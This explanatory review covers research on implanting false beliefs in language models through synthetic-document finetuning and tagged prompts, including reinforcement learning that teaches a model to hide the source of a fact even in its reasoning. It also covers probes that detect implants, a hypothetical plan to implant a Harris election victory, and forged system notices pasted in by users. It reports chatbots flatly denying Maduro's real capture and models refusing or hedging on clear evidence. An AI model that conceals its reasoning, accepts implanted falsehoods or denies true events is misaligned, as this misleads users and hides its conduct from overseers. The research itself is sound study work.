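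The researchers then added a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for acting on the fact without ever mentioning the tag, even in its reasoning. This raised the scores further, but it is hard to know what they measure after this training. Sutradhar and Roger themselves note that the model may have learned to stop mentioning its source without treating the fact as true.

The comparison was with 25 separate models, each finetuned on one false fact. The single model did nearly as well as these on questions about consequences and rough estimates, but it gave up the false version more readily when questions assumed the true one.

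Results were weakest for facts dated after the cutoff. On every test of whether the model used the fact in related tasks, it fell short of the models finetuned on that fact alone. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation is that the model has no earlier knowledge of such events, so it attributes them to the text it was given. If that is right, a model with no record of an event has nothing to contradict a false report of it, but it can also more easily tell that the prompt is its only source. Some of their after-cutoff facts, such as the physics laboratory CERN discovering a new fundamental force in March 2026 or Jupiter's Great Red Spot vanishing, were also hard to accept for other reasons.

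### Reading "false" from the activations

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model registers a claim as false without writing so. They used the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations from the middle layers into words. It relies on a matrix J, fitted separately for each layer, that converts the activations h at that layer into the form the model uses at its final layer. The model's own last step then turns the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

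token scores = last step (J × h)

The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were on a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". The list included Chinese words because Qwen's activations often translate into Chinese. The researchers made the count just after the model had processed the fact in the tag, and averaged it over layers 16 to 28.

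| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | true | 0.007 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | false | 0.534 |
| Finetuned on one false fact | that same false fact | 0.006 |
| Finetuned on one false fact | false facts from the other models | 0.324 |
| Trained with facts in the tag | true | 0.010 |
| Trained with facts in the tag | false | 0.013 |

Before finetuning, the model shows a clear difference between true and false. Each finetuned model no longer shows this difference for the false fact it was trained on, but largely still does for the others. The model trained with the tag no longer shows it for false facts in general when they are inside the tag. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same results, so the words did not disappear merely because training changed how the activations should be read.

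The effect of the training extended to ordinary false statements that Sutradhar and Roger put in the system prompt without any tag. The count was 1.74 for the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 for the trained ones, so the trained models were less likely to register these statements as false.

The lens seems to detect conflict with what a model has learned, and many of the false facts conflict strongly with that knowledge, such as the claim that light travels more slowly than sound. A claim about an event after the cutoff may produce few falsity words simply because the model has learned nothing that contradicts it. In that case, a low count would not show whether the event took place.

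### What happens to other inventions

Training a model to accept one invention might make it accept others. Sutradhar and Roger tested this with 24 pairs of names, each matching an invented thing with a real one of the same type. The invented ones included the Zarethian Accord of 1847, the battle of Endermoor and the Ondari River. They asked the model whether each was real or fictional, began its answer with "It is", and compared the probabilities of the next word:

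p(real) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

| Model | Mean p(real), real things | Mean p(real), invented things | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Finetuned on one false fact (mean of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained with facts in the tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The finetuned models went from almost never accepting an invented name to giving it about a one-in-three chance of being real, although they had not been trained on any of these names. They judged real things as well as before and still did well on famous fiction such as Hogwarts and Gotham, where the difference was 0.925, compared with 0.992 for the original model. Their judgement worsened most on unfamiliar inventions, presumably because a model has learned that Hogwarts comes from a novel but has only the strangeness of the name to go on for Endermoor.

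The original model's near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks because most of the real things are well known. For example, the invented Zarethian Accord is paired with the Treaty of Tordesillas, and the invented Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. Brzezinka's tests on Polish names suggest that a model can separate such pairs by fame alone. Finetuning clearly made the models worse at the test, but what they got worse at may be detecting unfamiliar names.

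### An implanted Harris victory

The 2024 election happened after Llama 3.3 70B's training cutoff, as did Assad's fall. Someone who wanted to implant a Harris victory in the model would start with a description of how it came about, in which Harris replaces Biden as the nominee and narrowly wins, and JD Vance remains a senator. The training documents would then include reports of the count, profiles of her cabinet, and textbook passages that mention her presidency in passing.

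Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that this would work. The model would probably state that Harris won, draw conclusions from it, and decline fewer questions about the election than before. It would do the same for Trump if the documents reported his victory. Falsehoods about events after the model's cutoff passed the adversarial probe even though the same model had also learned true facts from synthetic documents. A linear probe would therefore probably not distinguish the model trained on the Harris documents from the one trained on the Trump documents based on which documents were true. Any difference it found would more likely come from plausibility, because text from 2023 makes her victory look less likely than his.

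A Harris victory would be harder to implant in a model with training data into 2025, which has processed many reports that Trump won. The claim "Harris won" is in the same before-cutoff class as the Kansas vote, because it contradicts reports but nothing basic about the world. But the presidential election received far more coverage than Kansas's referendum, and more later events depended on it, so the training would have much more to override.

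Slocum and colleagues found that the strength of an implanted fact can be roughly predicted from the probability the untouched model gives to the false answer in two-choice questions. Across the 24 facts, the two correlated at between 0.39 and 0.64, depending on the test. A 2025 model presumably gives "Harris won" a very low probability, so the implant should be weaker than for a model with a 2023 cutoff. It might resemble the false law of gravity, which the model used in some settings and rejected in others. The adversarial probe missed three of five before-cutoff events, but five is too few to predict whether it would catch this one.

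Someone who suspected an implant could also look for it without knowing whether the event was real. The synthetic documents in these experiments used words such as "surprising" and "unprecedented" far more often than ordinary web pages do, and finetuned models often mentioned the implanted fact when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. When Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently learned a fact and asked what it was, the models mentioned the implanted one about as often whether the researchers called it true or false. These questions detect heavy training on one subject, and would work just as well if the documents were about Trump's real victory.

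### Whether probes measure belief

A critic can object that none of this shows what a model believes. Slocum and colleagues write in their summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science blog that high probe error rates suggest a model genuinely believes the implanted facts. But their own results show that the standard probe can't settle this alone. It made errors both on finetuned facts and on facts from a false system prompt, and the prompted models often abandoned those facts in argument. If belief includes some steadiness under challenge, a probe can have high error rates even when the model doesn't believe the facts.

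When the adversarial probe catches an implanted fact, it may be responding to something other than falsehood, as Slocum and colleagues acknowledge. They broke one such probe down into simpler features. Some responded to false statements, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to words for what is normal or traditional. The researchers think the probe was partly relying on how often the synthetic documents call their claims surprising. A model could treat a fact as true and still carry that trace of its training, so detection by the probe doesn't show that the model considers the fact false.

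Sutradhar and Roger use "believed" more cautiously, to mean that the model behaves as if a fact were true. Their lens results only partly match the model's behaviour. The lens found the most falsity words in the original model, which stuck to a false fact through two rebuttals in 0.6 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for the model trained with the tag. But within the trained model, the number of falsity words did not predict which facts it would give up (a correlation of 0.03). After reinforcement learning, there was a moderate correlation in the expected direction (−0.37).

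The question about the election, however, depends only on whether some measurement of the model differs between real and invented events when everything else is equal, and one can check that without deciding what counts as belief. The adversarial probes come closest to such a check. They flagged the false claim about Roman concrete, which conflicts with what is known about the material, but did not flag a failed uprising against Assad, which conflicted with nothing the model had learned. A probe that separated real events from invented ones would have flagged both.

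## What lets a model accept a true report of an event after its cutoff?

A model with fixed weights can learn of an event after its cutoff only from its context. In a chatbot, a true report of the event can enter the context in four ways.

| Route | Who supplies the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company that runs the service | A line naming the winner of the 2024 election |
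| User's message | The user | "Now that Trump has won, who will be in his cabinet?" |
| Document | The user, from another author | A pasted newspaper article of 7 November 2024 |
| Search results | Web publishers, through a search engine | Pages the software fetches for "who won the election" |

All four change the activations but not the weights. For example, a sentence naming Trump changes the activations when the model is later asked who won. The effect lasts for that chat, and the next user starts with the same weights and whatever context the company supplies.

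Each route gives the model text, and a false line naming Harris as the winner could arrive the same way. Whether the model accepts a report depends on how heavily it weighs the text against what it learned in training. Researchers call a disagreement between the two a knowledge conflict.

### The election result in Claude's system prompt

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, and for more than a year several of them included the election result. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the passage from May 2025. It contains the sentence "Donald Trump won the presidency over Kamala Harris", the date of his inauguration, and an instruction not to mention any of this unless it is relevant. Willison thinks the instruction was necessary because models tend to talk about what is in their system prompts, which are often far longer than the user's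 first message.

The technical publisher O'Reilly describes an earlier prompt that gave Claude's cutoff as October 2024 and named Trump as president. O'Reilly infers from the date that the model couldn't have known this without the prompt, but a model's training data can run past its stated cutoff.

The Claude 4 models had probably processed many reports of Trump's victory, since their system prompt gave a reliable cutoff of January 2025 and Anthropic's comparison table put the end of their training data in March 2025. But Willison points out that for most of the time people have been training language models, Trump has been falsely claiming that he won the 2020 election, and the models "got very good at saying that he hadn't". In a later post, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), Willison writes that without the prompt's line about Trump, this training and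 the cutoff date together led the model to deny that he was president.

He doesn't quote any such denials, but the explanation is plausible. A model trained into early 2025 had seen four years of text correcting the claim that Trump won in 2020, and only a few months of text reporting that he won in 2024. Claude Sonnet 4's grasp of those months was weak, judging by how many questions it declined in the tests by Pęzik and colleagues. The line may have worked partly by making the model use facts it already had, as the changed cutoff date may have done in Paleka and colleagues' test of GPT-4o.

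Anthropic dropped the line naming the election winner as newer models made it unnecessary. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) has no such line for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose cutoff is August 2025, or for Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026. But Haiku 4.5 has a January 2025 cutoff, and its prompt dated 9 November 2026 still names the winner (Anthropic, *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts*, 2026).

These prompts apply to the Claude apps, not to the API. A programmer who asks Haiku 4.5 about the election through the API therefore uses the same weights without the line, unless she adds one herself.

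### Neither agreeing nor denying

Anthropic could not write a system prompt line for every event. In the summer of 2024 France called a snap election, and a Claude model with training data to April 2024 could not give accurate information about its timing. Anthropic responded by stating the cutoff more clearly in the system prompt and the user interface. By 2025 its prompts had a general rule, still in the Haiku prompt, that Claude should avoid agreeing with or denying claims about events after its cutoff, since it can't verify them when the search tool is off. The rule for Opus 5, whose cutoff is May 2026, is almost the same.

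This policy is sensible for a model that has only the sentence to go on, because nothing in its weights separates a true post-cutoff sentence from a false one. But it also means that a user who truthfully tells Claude the news can't get it to agree, so Anthropic makes exceptions. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended access to both to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. The Haiku prompt describes these events, states that Claude knows about them "only from this notice", and tells it to confirm them if asked. Sutradhar and Roger's model also tended to attribute facts from after its cutoff to the text it had been given, and Anthropic openly asks for that attribution.

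The same prompt includes a warning that users can put text in their own messages and attribute it to Anthropic. A user could paste in a forged notice about an invented suspension, with the same layout and equally confident dates. The forgery would differ from the real notice in its position in the context, so a model has to trust text in the system prompt more than identical text in a user's message. That protects against users who lie, but not against false statements the company itself puts in the system prompt. Slocum and colleagues found that models generally used false facts from a system prompt, though they often gave them up when challenged. Models may give up true facts just as easily, in which case a persistent user could persuade a model to reject the real election result.

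### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

Early on Saturday 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela and announced that it had captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flown him out. Fortune had posted the Associated Press report by Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) by 8:35 that morning, Eastern time. Within hours of the raid, Wired asked four chatbots about it, and two denied that it had happened.

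CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), by researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, quotes the denials. The versions in the table come mostly from msinformationtech's *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News* (2026), a summary of Wired's article. The summary gets the most important fact wrong (see below) but matches the other accounts on which chatbot gave which answer.

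| Product | Version | Response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Free default version, training data to September 2024 | Denied it |
| Perplexity, an AI search service | Not disclosed | Denied it |
| Claude | Sonnet 4.5, cutoff January 2025 | Had no record of it, then searched and summarised the news |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 | Confirmed it and cited 15 sources |

The question was "Why did the United States invade Venezuela and capture its leader Nicolás Maduro?" ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and attributed the user's confusion to sensational headlines, social media misinformation, and people mistaking sanctions or rhetoric for military action. Perplexity replied that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025" and that contrary claims probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios".

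Claude had learned no more about the raid in training than ChatGPT had, and it also began by saying that no such thing had happened as of its cutoff. It then offered to search, and moments later its context contained news reports from that morning.

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with a training cutoff, but the Tow Center researchers blame routing, the automatic step that decides whether a question needs a search. When they put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. Nobody is likely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff can't have made the difference. Searches cost money and slow the answer, so chatbots don't run one every time. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, this led the system to use fewer computing resources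 on the question, and the answer may have relied on old data. CJR considers it a product defect when a company advertises live search and its chatbot doesn't search for a plain question about the news.

In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blames the failure on language models themselves, which he says lack "stable, revisable world models". He tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading about it and says OpenAI had "apparently already patched this particular problem".

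The routing explanation fits best, because Claude and Gemini are also language models with cutoffs and both got the answer right. But the evidence comes from a few single questions asked at different times. ChatGPT might have searched by chance later, OpenAI might have changed something, or the router might have responded to a topic that millions of people were suddenly asking about. Asking the same question fifty times within an hour could have separated chance from the other explanations, but no published account reports anyone doing so.

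### Pages that called the capture an invention

The day after the raid, an article on msinformationtech described the capture as "a hypothetical, fabricated news event" that Wired had made up to test chatbots. It praises ChatGPT's denial as factually correct. To fit the other two chatbots' answers to this account, it says that Claude summarised the morning's events "as they would have been reported if real" and that Gemini confirmed a "hypothetical attack". The article is dated 4 January 2026 but calls late 2025 a future date. It is signed by a software engineer called Irshad and doesn't mention AI help.

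The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* makes the same mistake, describing the capture as a "fabricated scenario" that Wired used to test how chatbots handle false information. It doesn't state who or what wrote it either.

However these pages came about, they summarize an article about a real event, keeping its details (the quotes, the versions, the number of citations) but wrongly saying that the event did not happen. Other chatbots may retrieve the pages when searching for the Wired test, and developers may include them in training data for other models. In that data, only the much larger number of reports that the capture was real would indicate that the pages are wrong.

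Accurate fact-checks can cause similar problems. EBU Spotlight is a verification service of European public broadcasters. Its article *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that AI tools had generated some of the viral pictures of Maduro in custody. The White House had confirmed the capture but released no official pictures of him. A model that relied heavily on the headline could conclude that the capture was also fake, although the article's second sentence confirms it.

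### When documents and training disagree

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) is the largest recent test of chatbots with search. For two weeks in February 2026, researchers put 2,100 questions to six products, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The questions were based on each day's stories from six BBC services, in languages including Turkish and Hindi. On properly formed questions, models were 88 to 96 percent accurate, which is high for news only hours old.

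When the researchers then added subtle false premises to the questions, accuracy fell to between 19 and 70 percent. The most easily misled model accepted the fabricated fact 64 percent of the time. Detecting a false premise was also partly a separate skill from answering correctly, as the model that detected the most false premises came second on accuracy.

Assume that the model accepts true premises as often as the models answered ordinary questions correctly, though the two aren't the same thing. If half the premises it was given were true, 58 to 60 percent of those it accepted would be true. A user who took its acceptance as a sign that a premise is true would therefore do little better than the 50 percent expected without asking.

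Wired phrased its question about Maduro like these trick questions, presupposing a startling event and asking for the reason. Training a chatbot to challenge false premises could therefore make it more likely to challenge a true premise that sounds false, and its score would still improve on a test made up only of false premises.

Models can also fail to use good evidence. *LiveFact* (2026), a fake-news benchmark updated with new claims, tests whether models can use a set of evidence to judge a claim real, fake or ambiguous. The December 2025 edition has 4,222 claims, split almost equally among the three categories. Models often answered "ambiguous" even when the evidence directly contradicted the claim. In other cases they refused to answer, apparently because the claim mentioned a war zone and political leaders. A question about American troops seizing a president contains similar words,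 so models might refuse to answer it too.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) studies the opposite error, in which an outdated document overrides a correct answer that the model would have given without it. For example, a model that has learned the election result could run a search that returns a forecast from the morning of 5 November 2024. The forecast is genuine and was accurate when 538 published it. Trusting documents over training would correct ChatGPT's answer about Maduro, but could make its answer about the election wrong unless it also checked the dates.

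### Whether newer chatbots do better

Chatbots appear to handle recent news better than they did in 2024. According to the Benton Institute, the chatbots that missed Biden's withdrawal in July 2024 also continued to list him as a candidate when asked who was running. By February 2026, the best models were answering more than nine in ten questions about same-day news. However, the two tests used different products and questions, and a BBC story that has been online for some hours is easier to find than news that broke minutes ago.

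Companies have also changed the instructions they give their models. Breunig (2025) compared Claude's prompts and found that Anthropic instructed Claude 3.7 to answer most queries from its own knowledge first but encouraged Claude 4 to search. In the Claude 4 instructions that Willison reproduces, Anthropic tells the model to search immediately when a topic is time-sensitive. In April 2026, Anthropic told Opus 4.7 to use a tool whenever one could supply missing information.

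Failures still occurred. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reprints a long argument with ChatGPT about Maduro's capture. The post was published in April, three months after the capture. In May, researchers at Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That figure covers every kind of factual error, so it doesn't show how often the chatbots denied real events.

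### How far a report should move a model

Bayes' rule gives the right amount of trust for a report, if one can estimate the inputs. Let E be the event and R the report that reaches the model. Then

P(E | R) / P(not E | R) = [P(E) / P(not E)] × [P(R | E) / P(R | not E)]

The first fraction on the right is the prior, written as odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the report is to reach the model if the event happened than if it didn't. The table applies the rule to two priors and three kinds of report. All the figures except the results are made up.

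| Report | Likelihood ratio | Prior 50% (either candidate wins in 2024) | Prior 0.1% (the US captures Maduro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's remark | 20 | 95% | 2% |
| An article on an unfamiliar site | 100 | 99% | 9% |
| Matching reports from several news organisations | 10,000 | 99.99% | 91% |

A model that followed the rule would believe a user who named either candidate as the winner, but would doubt a user who truthfully told it about Maduro. Both responses follow correctly from the information it has, and the same reasoning leads it to accept a plausible invention on evidence too weak to convince it of a surprising truth.

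Given these numbers, ChatGPT was justified in doubting the question about Maduro but not in writing "That didn't happen", because 2 percent isn't zero and a search would have moved it from the top row of the table to the bottom one.

Neither chatbot had evidence against the capture, so the only basis for their denials was that the event was unlikely. Maduro would have been president in late 2025 whether or not American forces were going to seize him in January, so that fact has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have changed Perplexity's estimate. The absence of any report in ChatGPT's training data also has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the data ended more than a year before the capture.

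Unlikely events do happen, and more of them happen the longer a model stays in use after its cutoff. Suppose there were 2,000 independent events as improbable as Maduro's capture, each with a 0.1 percent chance of happening since a model's cutoff. On average two of them would happen, and the chance that none did would be about 14 percent. A model that denied every such claim would probably deny some true ones, which are also the ones people would be asking about.

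The likelihood ratio is harder to judge than the prior. Two independent reports with a likelihood ratio of 100 each combine to give a ratio of 10,000, but two sites that copied the same article count as one report. For example, msinformationtech and The AI Report both summarised Wired, so a model that counted them as separate evidence that the capture was fictional would be far too confident.

A search that finds no reports of an event is also evidence against it, if a real event would have left traces. Suppose that a search in December 2024 had a 99 percent chance of returning reports of a Harris victory if she had won, and no chance if she hadn't. Finding none would lower the probability that she won from 50 percent to 1 percent. If a search would find a real but minor court ruling only 30 percent of the time, finding nothing would lower the probability of the ruling from 50 percent to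 41 percent.

### The cost of believing too much or too little

A model without search faces a tradeoff between rejecting true reports and accepting invented ones. In Zhang and Stadie's test, GLM-5.3 Flash rejected 20 percent of the genuine news passages and missed 8 percent of the invented ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 68 percent of the genuine passages and missed none of the invented ones.

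If each model filtered 1,000 passages, 100 of them invented, GLM would reject 180 true reports and accept 8 false ones. Claude would reject 612 true reports and accept no false ones. Claude's extra rejections would be justified only if accepting one false report did more harm than rejecting 54 true ones (432 extra rejections divided by 8). If 500 of the passages were invented, GLM would reject 100 true reports and accept 40 false ones, while Claude would reject 340 true reports and still accept no false ones. The threshold would then fall from 54 true reports to 6.

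How readily a model should believe a report therefore depends on where the text comes from. A chatbot that reads mostly established news sites should believe most of what it reads, while one that checks viral rumours should believe much less. The same model often does both jobs and may have to work out which one it is doing from the text alone.

Search can reduce both errors at once, as Google results did in the test by Chen, Huang and Dhingra, but the news in that test was already days or months old. In the first minutes after a raid on Caracas, a search may find only one report, which leaves the model nearly back to judging one sentence by how likely it sounds.
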